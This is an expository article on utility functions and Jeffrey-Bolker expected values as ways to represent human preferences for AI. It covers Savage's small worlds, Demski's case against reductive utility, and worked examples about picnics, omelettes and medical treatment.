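# Utility Functions and Expected Values as Representations of Human Preferences for AI

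## Preferences, utility and the question of what is being valued

A utility function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent likes better. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything that can deliberate and act, including a machine. Economists and philosophers have long used utility functions to study choice under uncertainty, and researchers who hope to build AI systems that act on human preferences now use them too. A less familiar method assigns numbers directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "my sister is happy". Each number, called the event's expected value, measures how good it would be to learn that the event is true. The two methods often recommend the same choices, but they assign numbers to different things, which changes what a designer has to specify before an AI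 can hold anyone's values.

### From a ranking to numbers

Both methods represent a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options from better to worse. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take her lunch to the park. She likes a dry picnic best, lunch at home next, and a wet picnic least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two conditions for such a ranking. It must be complete, meaning that Ana can compare any two options, even if she finds them equally good. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a dry picnic is at least as good as lunch at home, and lunch at home is at least as good as a wet picnic, then a dry picnic is at least as good as a wet one.

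Philosophers dispute both conditions. Completeness is a demanding condition when the options differ in kind. Many decision theorists deny that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and most accept a weaker condition from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey: a person may have gaps in her ranking, provided she could fill them without breaking the other rules. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". It involves someone who holds A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. She ends with what she had at the start, minus the payment, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

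When the options are finite in number, a complete and transitive ranking can be represented by numbers that show only the order of the options. Giving the wet picnic 0, the dry picnic 1 and lunch at home any number in between reproduces Ana's ranking. This is an ordinal utility function, and it determines very little about what she should choose when the weather is uncertain. Suppose Ana puts the probability of rain at 0.4, where a probability is her degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the picnic's expected utility is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Utilities of 0.5 and 0.75 for lunch at home both fit her ranking, but she should go to the park if the utility is 0.5 and stay home if it is 0.75.

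So we need to know how far apart the options are, as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these distances with lotteries. For example, an experimenter could offer Ana a ticket that gives her a dry picnic with some probability and a wet one otherwise, then raise the probability of a dry picnic until she likes the ticket and lunch at home equally. If that happens at three in four, lunch at home has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where the wet picnic is 0 and the dry picnic is 1.

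| | Rain (probability 0.4) | No rain (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lunch at home | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana stays in. If the forecast improved and she put the chance of rain at 0.2, the picnic would score 0.8 and she would go, although her preferences would be the same.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If the wet picnic is assigned 1 and the dry one 5, staying home gets 4 and the picnic has an expected utility of 3.4, so the choice is the same. This arbitrariness is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to serve several people. Two people can have the same preferences over every option and lottery, even if one is delighted by the best option and the other only finds it less bad than the rest. Their utility functions will not show this difference, so a designer cannot simply add Ana's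 numbers to her brother's.

The lecture notes *Utility* use the word "utility" for whatever moves an agent to act, rather than for pleasure or welfare. This includes what leads a mother to knowingly accept hardship for her children, and the wish of someone in an abusive relationship to please her partner, even if the partner has manipulated her into having it. Writing down a person's utilities describes her motives and implies no judgement about whether they are good.

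### What von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage proved

The sum above assumed that Ana should judge a gamble by its average. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from conditions on preference alone. Their agent ranks lotteries over a set of prizes, with known probabilities. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, a lottery that offers some chance of A is better than the same lottery with B in A's place. If a ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function on the prizes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

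Few real choices come with the chances printed on the ticket, and nobody handed Ana her 0.4. Leonard Savage, a statistician, did without given chances in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the book in which, according to Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory*, the standard theory of rational choice finds its fullest expression. Savage began with states, which are ways the world might be that the agent does not control (rain, no rain), and with consequences, which are what she ends up with. An act is a function from states to consequences: it assigns one consequence to each state, as each row of the table does. Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, there is a probability function P on states and a utility function U on consequences such that she always ranks acts by

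EU(act) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(what the act yields in s).

Ana's beliefs and utilities can thus both be derived from her preferences. But the derivation requires her to have preferences about every possible assignment of consequences to states, including ones nobody could carry out, such as an act that brings a dry picnic if it rains and a wet one if it does not.

As Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, these theorems start from preferences, although people often assume that an agent has probabilities and utilities first and that her preferences are calculated from them. On the standard interpretation, the numbers are mathematical constructs with no further reality. Easwaran finds this unsatisfying and builds a theory that starts from probability and utility, but his description of the orthodox view holds for both theorems above.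 They show that a utility function would fit a person if her preferences were orderly enough, but give no reason to think that a real person has one in her head for a machine to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* accordingly treats expected utility as an account of how people should choose, and distinguishes this from its use in classical economics to describe how they do choose.

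Von Neumann and Morgenstern assign utilities to prizes, and through them to lotteries, while Savage assigns them to consequences. Neither theorem settles what may count as a prize or a consequence, because the mathematics works for any set. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the best-known theorems of this family are those of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey. They all turn sufficiently rich and coherent preferences into numbers, but they differ in their constraints and in their ontologies. An ontology is the set of things and concepts someone uses to describe the world. Although a proof can leave its ontology in the background, an engineer has to choose one.

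### Worlds and events

*Utility* concludes that people's desires are for possible states of the world, although we ordinarily speak of wanting things, such as tea, a concert ticket or a larger flat. In its example, someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and would not be satisfied by a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe. How much detail a state needs depends on what the person cares about. "A dry picnic" doesn't specify whether Ana's friend turns up, so if Ana cares about that, the utility she assigns to a dry picnic depends on her beliefs about the friend.

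We can add detail to a description until it settles everything Ana cares about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, another part of the same lecture notes, calls an outcome of that kind a "concern". If we keep adding detail until the description settles everything, including the position of every leaf in the park, the result is a complete description called a world. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents and on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) against the view that preferences are a computable function of complete physical worlds.

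An event, which philosophers also call a proposition, is anything that can be true or false of the world, such as "it rains". From "it rains" and "the friend comes", one can form the events "it rains and the friend comes", "it rains or the friend comes", and "it does not rain". An algebra of events is a collection of events that is closed under "and", "or" and "not", meaning that combining its members in these ways always gives another member. Two tosses of a coin can illustrate the two ways to construct an algebra.

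If the two coin tosses are all there is to know, there are four possible worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter gives the first toss. An event is a set of worlds. "The first toss lands heads" is {HH, HT}, and "the second toss lands heads" is {HH, TH}. "And" gives the worlds that two sets share, here just HH. "Or" gives the worlds in at least one of the sets, and "not" gives the worlds outside a set. Four worlds form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so there are 16 events, including the empty set, which cannot be true, and the set of all four worlds, which cannot be false.

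We can also start with events instead of worlds. Let F be the sentence "the first toss lands heads" and S the sentence "the second toss lands heads". Combining F and S in every way with "and", "or" and "not", and counting logically equivalent combinations as the same event, again gives 16 events. Four of them could be true and cannot be made more specific by further combining: "F and S", "F and not S", "not F and S", and "neither F nor S". These play the same role as HH, HT, TH and TT did before, but we derive them from other events instead of listing them at the start.

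With two tosses, the starting point makes no difference. It matters when there is always another question to ask. Adding the sentence "the coin rolls off the table after the first toss" splits each of the four most specific events in two, which makes eight of them and 256 events in all. Another sentence would split them again. Anyone who begins with worlds has to assume that this splitting eventually ends at the worlds, but Demski stresses that beginning with events does not require this assumption. Ana can believe to degree 0.5 that the first toss lands heads without having, even in principle, a complete description of anything. In the 1960s, Jeffrey worked out a rule for assigning values to events in the same way.

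### Trees, happy people and models that contain neither

Suppose Ana also wants the wood behind her town to have as many trees as possible. Someone gives this goal to a machine that models the wood as a list of particles with their positions and velocities. The list has no entries for trees. It in some sense contains all the facts about them, but to extract those facts the machine needs a rule for which arrangements of particles count as trees, and Ana cannot supply it. She recognises trees when she sees them, but has never had to decide whether a stump that sprouts again counts as one, or when a seedling becomes one.

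Missing detail is only part of the problem. A botanist may describe a grove of aspens, with thousands of trunks growing from a single root system, as one organism. Ana's wish made sense in the terms she used, but those terms do not determine whether the grove adds one to her total or several thousand. A wish for happy people would be even harder to interpret, since nobody can say which arrangements of particles are happy.

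This is the ontology problem: how to keep values when the concepts used to state them change, or how to transfer them to an agent whose model lacks those concepts. Ana faces it when she tries to transfer her values to the machine, even if her own concepts never change. She would also face it without the machine if she took up botany, because her concepts would change.

The question of what is being valued is harder to answer for systems that learn their own concepts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts automatically until the program does well on its task. In the process, the network learns internal distinctions that no engineer chose. One may match "tree" for all practical purposes. Another may track a green texture that appears with trees in the training photographs but can also appear on a carpet. Physicists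 know what their variables stand for, but engineers do not know beforehand which distinctions a network will learn, and further training can change them.

An engineer could choose among several kinds of input for such a system's utility function. Camera images would be easy to specify, but Ana wants real trees, and a painted backdrop might score as well as a wood. Using complete physical worlds would rule out the backdrop, but it would require a rule for identifying trees, which nobody has, and a physics that later discoveries will not overturn. The network's internal distinctions are available only after training, and somebody would still have to establish which of them, if any, corresponds to what Ana meant. John Wentworth calls this last question the pointers problem, and in *The Pointers Problem* he locates the conceptual difficulty in establishing this correspondence rather than in the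 values themselves.

In a comment probably from October 2022, Demski replied to the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who doubted that people have utility functions at all. Demski called the utility function a poor way to think about values, "because what is it a function of", and said that nobody is committed to a particular low-level description of the universe as its input. He thought the problem was easy to avoid by letting expected values represent what an agent prefers, without worrying about which utility function might underlie them. He said this seemed true to him but was not a knockdown argument. A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* had already agreed with him that the ontology problem is real, but thought the event-based theory offered at best a hint of a solution, because someone still has to specify the language in which events are stated and how their values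 change as the agent observes more. It is therefore unclear whether expected values avoid the problem or move it to the choice of events.

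## Utility functions over complete descriptions of the world

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against a position he calls "reductive utility", which combines three claims: that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a utility function that gives each world a number, and that a computer could calculate this number from a description of the world. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, so we need to look at the reasons for each.

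### The reasons for the view

On the low-level view, the universe consists of basic stuff, such as particles or fields, and everything there is to know about it is a set of facts about that stuff. No basic fact follows from the others, and together they determine everything else. Demski calls this kind of description a "view from nowhere", Thomas Nagel's phrase, because it does not depend on anyone's perspective. He allows a few exceptions, such as beliefs about one's own location in the universe. Physical worlds are appealing because they leave nothing out. If physics determines everything else, two worlds that match particle for particle also match in their trees, friendships and happy people. Ana may never have heard of particles, but a description at that level would still cover whatever she cares about.

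If utility is a function of worlds, an agent can have preferences about how things are, whether or not she finds out. It also follows that once all the facts about a world are fixed, there can be no further uncertainty about how good that world is. Ana may be unsure whether a sprouting stump counts as a tree, and so whether a wood full of sprouting stumps is what she wanted. On this view, either some fact about the world answers her question, or her utility function already contains an answer that she has yet to discover. Demski makes the same point about moral facts, saying that if there are any, they must be derivable from facts about the universe.

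To define computability, Demski represents a world as an endless string of true-or-false answers, one for each basic fact. A utility function is computable if some program can take this string and any margin of error, however small, and output a number within that margin of the correct utility in finite time. The obvious argument for requiring computability is that an agent cannot use a function it cannot evaluate. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that a general can tell which of two moves is more likely to win a war without working out the probability of victory. Demski answered with the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It relies on quick estimates of unfinished positions, but it learned them from feedback that required a way to score finished games. Requiring computability excludes some simple preferences about an endless future, which is one of Demski's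 reasons for rejecting the requirement.

### Caring about what one never observes

The low-level view has an advantage over accounts of preference based on reward. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards as it acts and learns to maximize their total. Demski notes that a utility function over worlds can depend on things the agent does not observe, and he calls this incompatible with standard reinforcement learning "in a way that matters".

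Suppose Ana's sister moves to a remote island, and Ana receives letters in her sister's name every month. In one world the sister is happy and writes cheerful letters. In another she is miserable, and a forger writes the same letters. Ana never finds out. If a reward depends only on what Ana reads, both worlds receive the same total, but a utility function can assign 1 to the first world and 0 to the second.

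The difference also affects what Ana should do. Before her sister leaves, Ana can pay for a doctor on the island or for a forger. With the doctor, the probability that her sister will be happy and write cheerful letters is 0.8. With the forger, cheerful letters are certain, but the probability that her sister will be happy is only 0.3. An agent that maximises reward from letters hires the forger, whereas Ana hires the doctor because her sister is then more likely to be happy.

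A theory can have this advantage without describing worlds physically, or without using complete worlds at all. A theory that assigns values directly to events can also represent Ana's preference, because "My sister is happy" is true or false whether or not any evidence of it reaches her.

### The detectors inside the function

If utility is a function of particles but Ana cares about trees, the function has to identify which arrangements of particles are trees. Demski uses the examples of beauty and consciousness. He writes that the utility function must contain a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector, because the world it takes as input contains only quarks.

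We can separate the two parts of Ana's function by writing

U(w) = u(T(w)),

where w is a complete physical world, T(w) is the number of trees in it, and u is the value Ana puts on having that many trees. Ana can supply u easily. If she simply wants as many trees as possible and regards each extra one as equally good, u(n) = n will do. All the difficulty is in T, because Ana has no rule for telling which arrangements of particles are trees. If she also cares about happiness, U needs a second detector.

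A defender can reply that Ana may have a function without being able to state it. One commenter similarly argued that nobody has to imagine every real number to understand a function on the real numbers, so nobody has to imagine every outcome to have a utility function on outcomes. This is true of functions with a short rule, such as "multiply the number by itself", but we know of no such rule for defining trees in terms of particles. So Ana's preferences may have this form, but an engineer who wants to give them to a machine still needs T.

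T also depends on current physics. If a new theory replaces particles with something else, the old detector has no input and someone must build another, even if Ana's liking for trees has not changed. The reviewer who thought Demski offered only a hint of a solution said it was more natural to specify preferences in terms of the things an agent cares about, such as human welfare.

### Whether anyone needs to hold the view

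Demski acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man, since he could not recall seeing anyone set out the low-level view in writing. But he later explained that another alignment researcher had prompted the post by saying something similar around 2019. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post, wrote that he felt dread as he read it, because he held the view at the time and had relied on it when discussing how to reason with degrees of belief.

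Some people held this view, but that does not show that everyone who uses utility functions must. One commenter denied evaluating utility on quarks. The commenter said that the inputs are models of the world, and that we decide how much these models include. For example, if all that matters is whether someone ever presses a certain button, the commenter thought the two outcomes "pressed" and "never pressed" were enough. Demski objected that these two outcomes cannot represent what an agent observes, which is only whether someone has pressed the button so far. The commenter replied that the utility function can use a smaller set of outcomes than the agent's beliefs do.

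This reply works as a defence of utility functions. Savage's theorem also uses separate sets for what the agent has beliefs about and what she values. But Demski pointed out that the reply gives up the low-level view, on which the agent has beliefs about and values the same complete worlds. He also asked how an agent would then find the expected value of an arbitrary event, such as one whose description mentions neither outcome.

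Another commenter proposed that a utility function could use everyday objects from the start. The utility function of someone who cares about people would include a model of a person, with many adjustable details. The agent would learn physics later, as a finer account of how these objects behave. Demski doubted that people have a settled list of such objects. For example, someone might value beautiful things that nobody will ever see, and it is unclear what kind of object that value concerns. The commenter thought this value too ill-defined to count against the proposal, but agreed that human preferences would be very hard to write out.

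In these exchanges Demski conceded a good deal. He agreed that the post had not made much of a case against utility functions in general, and had argued only that there was a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view that includes them. In a later comment he wrote that he had wanted to make three points:

- An agent's beliefs can attach directly to events, without any worlds.
- Her utilities can attach directly to events as well.
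- A utility function that no program can compute looks strange if we start from worlds, but less strange if we start from expected values and derive the function on worlds from them.

He said he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" instead of arguing for these separately. The concession matters because the objections to the low-level view do not all apply to the same claim. Most of the trouble with detectors comes from requiring outcomes to be physical worlds. An outcome described in terms of trees needs no rule for finding them among particles, although someone still has to say what counts as a tree. But such an outcome leaves a great deal unspecified, so we then have to ask what its utility measures.

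### Savage's small worlds

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in the 1950s, defines the world as the object the person is concerned with, and a state as a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. A world can be as small as a single egg or as large as the history of the universe. If the world is the one brown egg in a box of twelve, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. If the world is the whole box, the same sentence is true in 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

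Savage objected to using the history of the universe for every problem, though he saw the temptation. His main objection was that the idea is vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its generality. He also thought it hopeless in practice. A person who followed the proverb "look before you leap" to its logical end would choose one plan for the rest of her life, covering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not plan even a picnic this way. They have to isolate a manageable problem, which he called a small world, and apply the theory there, though he could give no general rule for choosing one.

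In the low-level view, a complete physical description of the universe includes Ana and whatever she decides to do. Savage's states leave out whatever she controls, even in the largest of his worlds, which he called the grand world. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out, his theory therefore gives an agent no degrees of belief about her own acts, such as "Ana goes to the park".

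### The spoiled omelette

In Savage's best-known example of a small world, a cook making breakfast has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Suppose the cook, Ana, puts the probability that the egg is rotten at 0.1 and has the utilities below. The acts and outcomes are Savage's, and the numbers are illustrative.

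| | Egg is good (probability 0.9) | Egg is rotten (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs lost: 0 | 9 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.8 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost: 7 | Five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.1 |

Ana should break the egg straight into the bowl. But "no omelette" does not describe everything she cares about, because it does not specify what she will eat instead. Suppose that if there is bread in the house she can make toast, and she gives that outcome a utility of 2. If there is no bread she will go hungry all morning, which she gives −6. She thinks there is a 0.75 chance of bread, whatever the state of the egg. The utility of "no omelette" is then

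0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0.

The 0 in the table is therefore an expected value that depends on both how much Ana likes toast and what she believes about the bread. If she finds the cupboard empty, the number her utility function assigns to "no omelette" falls from 0 to −6, even though her tastes have not changed. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 8.4, so she should now use the saucer.

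We could add bread to the table as a further pair of states, and Savage would have allowed it. He dealt in the same way with a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, by doubling the number of states. But the new outcomes would leave things out too. "Toast" does not specify whether there is any butter, so its utility of 2 is an average over the possible answers. In general, if a description D can be filled in as D₁, D₂ and so on, with exactly one of these true whenever D is, then

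U(D) = the sum, over all i, of P(Dᵢ given D) × U(Dᵢ),

where P(Dᵢ given D) is the probability of Dᵢ on the assumption that D is true. The averaging makes no difference only when the missing details make no difference to Ana. A description that settles everything she cares about has the same utility however we fill in the rest. Any other utility is an expected value, even if she has never thought of it as one.

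Savage made the same point with the example of Jones, a man choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. How well each choice turns out depends on events that are still uncertain. The fragile convertible is worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm region that he hopes for, and either car would be a mistake if his family fell ill and needed the money. Savage concluded that a consequence in a small world is really an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. He then proved that, if a small world satisfies his axioms, the expected utilities of those grand-world acts serve as the utilities of the small-world consequences.

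### Where a small world goes wrong

His proof guarantees the utilities but not the probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that having an umbrella is worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. On average, an umbrella is worth 2. A ticket that gives her an umbrella only if it rains is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A raffle ticket with a 0.75 chance of an umbrella, whatever the weather, is also worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so she likes the two tickets equally. Anyone who treats "an umbrella" as an outcome with a fixed utility will infer that she puts the probability of rain at 0.75, when she puts it at 0.5. The inference is safe only if the difference in value between the prizes is the same whether or not the event happens. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a usable test that avoided referring to the grand world.

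The omelette calculation can go wrong for a similar reason. Suppose a rotten egg suggests that nobody has shopped lately, so the chance of bread is 0.75 overall but only 0.25 if the egg is rotten. Ana loses the omelette only when the egg is rotten, so the correct utility for that outcome is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−6) = −4. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected utility of 8.6, which is lower than the saucer's. If Ana used the overall chance of bread, she would enter 0 in the table and make the wrong choice.

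Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, objects on these grounds that Savage's formula is sure to give correct answers only for grand-world decisions, in which the state and the chosen act together settle everything the agent cares about. Real decisions are about small worlds, so Joyce wants a rule that gives the same answer however finely we divide up the possibilities. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also raised this problem against the philosopher David Lewis, and the paper proposes a variant of Lewis's theory to address it.

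In the comments on his post, Demski accepted that small worlds make Savage's theory much less demanding, since a cook can easily consider six outcomes. But he thought the theory then needs an account of where the values of those outcomes come from, how an agent enlarges a small world that proves too small, and how the numbers in different small worlds should agree. Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, had already taken a step towards this by keeping Savage's distinction between acts, states and outcomes but treating all three as propositions. "There is no omelette" and "there is no omelette but there is bread" are then both events, and Ana can assign a value to either.

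## Expected values assigned directly to events

Joyce took this approach from Richard Jeffrey, who dropped the division between acts, states and outcomes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's beliefs and preferences are all about events. Every event X that she considers possible has a probability P(X) and an expected value V(X), which Jeffrey called its desirability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences can be represented by such probabilities and expected values, so philosophers call the result Jeffrey-Bolker theory.

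Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, suggest two ways to understand V. The first, which we have used so far, is that V measures how good it would be to learn that an event is true. The second is that V(X) is higher than V(Y) if an agent who could make one of them true would pick X. Nobody can observe either comparison directly, because people rarely control which events happen, so researchers must rely on what people report. Samet and Schmeidler hope that brain measurements and the preferences people express online will make such reports more reliable. However, many of the experiments they have in mind asked people to compare consumer goods, which is very different from asking how good it would be if a sister were happy.

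### The averaging rule

The theory has one rule for values. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

This is an average of the two values, weighted by each event's probability. We divide by P(X) + P(Y) to make the two probabilities add to 1, because someone who learns "X or Y" can rule out everything else.

Suppose Ana is ill and waiting to hear whether a hospital will treat her. Let T be "Ana has the treatment" and W be "Ana gets well". The treatment is unpleasant, which lowers her utility by 1 whether or not she gets well.

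| Event | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and W | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| T and not-W | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| not-T and W | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| not-T and not-W | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

T is true in the first two rows and false in the last two, so

V(T) = (2.7 − 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 6.5

V(not-T) = (2 + 0) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 3.33.

Ana should therefore hope to hear that the hospital will treat her. Applying the rule to all four rows gives 4.6, the value of an event that is certain to be true, such as "T or not-T". This figure measures how good Ana expects things to be before she hears anything. Learning T would raise it to 6.5, and learning not-T would lower it to 3.33. The values of an event and its opposite always lie on either side of the starting figure, unless both equal it.

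When two events can both be true, we have to split them into cases that don't overlap before averaging. "T or W" covers the first three rows, so its value is 4.6 / 0.6 = 7.67. Averaging V(T) and V(W) directly would count the first row twice. An event that Ana considers impossible has no value, because calculating it would require dividing by its probability, which is 0.

### Dividing an event further

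The first row assigns 9 to "T and W" but leaves open whether the treatment has side effects. Suppose Ana gives "T and W, with side effects" a probability of 0.1 and a value of 8, and "T and W, without side effects" a probability of 0.2 and a value of 9.5. Then

V(T and W) = (0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 9.5) / 0.3 = 2.7 / 0.3 = 9.

The value is still 9, and V(T) is still 6.5. More generally, if exactly one of the events E₁, E₂ and so on must be true, then

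V(X) = the sum, over all i, of P(Eᵢ given X) × V(X and Eᵢ).

Jeffrey's rule holds between any event and its parts, so no level of description has to be the lowest. Joyce wanted this property in a theory of choice and calls it partition invariance. We used a formula of the same form as Jeffrey's rule to fill in the outcome "no omelette".

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, how good it is to swim and get cramp depends on whether she drowns, and so on. Broome grants that this chain might end at complete worlds, but Jeffrey's theory can assign a value to the swim without assuming that the chain ends.

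The rule requires Ana's numbers to be consistent with each other, but it does not set their values. If she thinks about the side effects and decides that recovering with them is worth only 7, the average is 8.67, which conflicts with the 9 she started with. She then has to change the 9, the 7 or one of the other numbers, and the theory does not determine which.

### What Bolker proved

We started with Ana's probabilities and values and worked out which events she prefers. Bolker's theorem works in the other direction, as Savage's does. It starts from a ranking of events and gives conditions under which some probabilities and values would produce that ranking. Bolker first proved it in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). The title fits V fairly well. A measure is a quantity that adds up over incompatible events, like probability or the last column of the table, and V is the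 last column divided by probability. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) related the theorem to the classical theories of utility.

The agent's ranking of all events except the impossible one must be complete and transitive. Bolker adds conditions called averaging, impartiality and continuity, and a condition on the events themselves.

Averaging requires that if X and Y are incompatible and X is better than Y, then "X or Y" ranks below X and above Y. If X and Y are equally good, "X or Y" is as good as either. Averaging resembles the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but Broome points out that it is much weaker. Independence applies to lotteries with any probabilities, whereas the probabilities in "X or Y" are those the agent already gives to X and Y.

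Impartiality is harder to explain. Suppose one of two doctors, Adams or Brown, would treat Ana, and recovering is worth 9 with either. She gives "Adams treats her and she gets well" a probability of 0.2, and the same event with Brown a probability of 0.1. Now join each with "not-T and not-W", which has a probability of 0.4 and a value of 0:

V(well with Adams, or neither treated nor well) = (0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.6 = 3

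V(well with Brown, or neither treated nor well) = (0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.8.

The first combination is better because the good news in it is more probable. So if two events are equally good, we can find out which one Ana thinks is more probable by joining each with a third event and seeing which combination she prefers. If she likes the combinations equally, she thinks the two events are equally probable. Impartiality requires that if she likes the combinations equally with one such third event, she also does with any other that is incompatible with both events and not exactly as good as they are.

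Broome admits that this explanation is unsatisfactory. The test makes sense only if we already assume that the agent weights values by probabilities, which is what the theorem should prove. He points out that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect, but this gives no reason to accept either that postulate or impartiality. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think impartiality has no justification apart from its use in deriving probabilities.

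Continuity requires, roughly, that very small changes to an event do not overturn a strict preference. If a sequence of events converges to X, and X is preferred to Y, then the events far enough along the sequence are also preferred to Y.

The theorem requires that every possible event can be divided into smaller possible events, without end. The algebra must also contain the "or" of any collection of its events, even an infinite one. We can picture the events as pieces of a line one metre long, where the length of a piece is its probability. Ana's four rows are pieces of 30, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, and we can cut each piece again. A single point has no length, so it does not count as a piece. Points represent complete worlds, so the theorem leaves complete worlds out of the algebra.

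Given these conditions, there is a probability function P and a value function V that obey the averaging rule, such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when V(X) is higher than V(Y). Usually, more than one pair of functions meets these requirements.

*An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker's later account for philosophers, explains what each condition contributes. The expression x × P(T) − P(T)V(T), where x is any number, is 0.4x − 2.6 in Ana's case and equals zero when x is 6.5, the value of T. Bolker proved that averaging and some continuity assumptions are enough to give a function of this general kind, which adds up over incompatible events, rises with x and is zero when x equals the event's value. Those conditions don't guarantee that the function comes from a single set of probabilities, but adding impartiality does.

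The requirement that events be endlessly divisible is a serious drawback, since no person or computer can represent infinitely many events. Savage's theorem also needs infinitely many states, but Mongin and Baccelli point out that economists have equally powerful theorems for finitely many, whereas the finite versions of Bolker's theorem do not establish how far a ranking determines P and V. A designer can avoid this difficulty by not deriving the numbers from preferences. One commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* noted that we can adopt the averaging rule as an axiom, alongside the usual axioms of probability. The rule then works for the four events in Ana's table, but the designer has to get the probabilities and values from somewhere else.

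### Learning that an event is true

When Ana learns that an event E is true, her new value for X is her old value for "X and E":

new V(X) = V(X and E).

This follows from the averaging rule. Once she knows E, the parts of X in which E is false no longer count, and the remaining parts keep their values and relative probabilities. Joyce's definition of the value of one event on the supposition of another reduces to the same formula when supposing something means treating it as learned.

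Suppose a doctor Ana trusts tells her that she will get well, but she still does not know whether she will have the treatment. Her value for T rises from 6.5 to 9, which is V(T and W), and her value for not-T rises from 3.33 to 10. She used to hope for the treatment and now hopes to avoid it, because she is going to recover anyway and the treatment is unpleasant. Her preferences among the four detailed events in the table have not changed. Her overall expectation has risen from 4.6 to 9.4, which was the value of W before she heard the news.

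The reviewer of Demski's post complained that someone still has to specify how the values of events change as the agent observes more. This rule specifies that for events the agent can already think about. But if Ana learns that she has a disease she has never heard of, she has no earlier value for "X and E" to look up.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could carry out. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. In Broome's example, an act brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. To rank this act, a person has to imagine that the coin controls the weather, although she knows it does not.

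Jeffrey's theory does not require such acts. "The coin lands heads and the weather is fine" is an event, and Ana can believe it to whatever degree seems right to her. Joining events with "or" does not change her beliefs about causes. Jeffrey thought this was the main virtue of his theory.

Jeffrey's theory also avoids the problem with Ana's umbrella, which was worth 3 to her in the rain and 1 in dry weather. Savage's theory requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state, so it has to treat an umbrella in the rain and an umbrella in dry weather as different outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory, "Ana has an umbrella and it rains" and "Ana has an umbrella and it stays dry" are already different events, so their values can differ.

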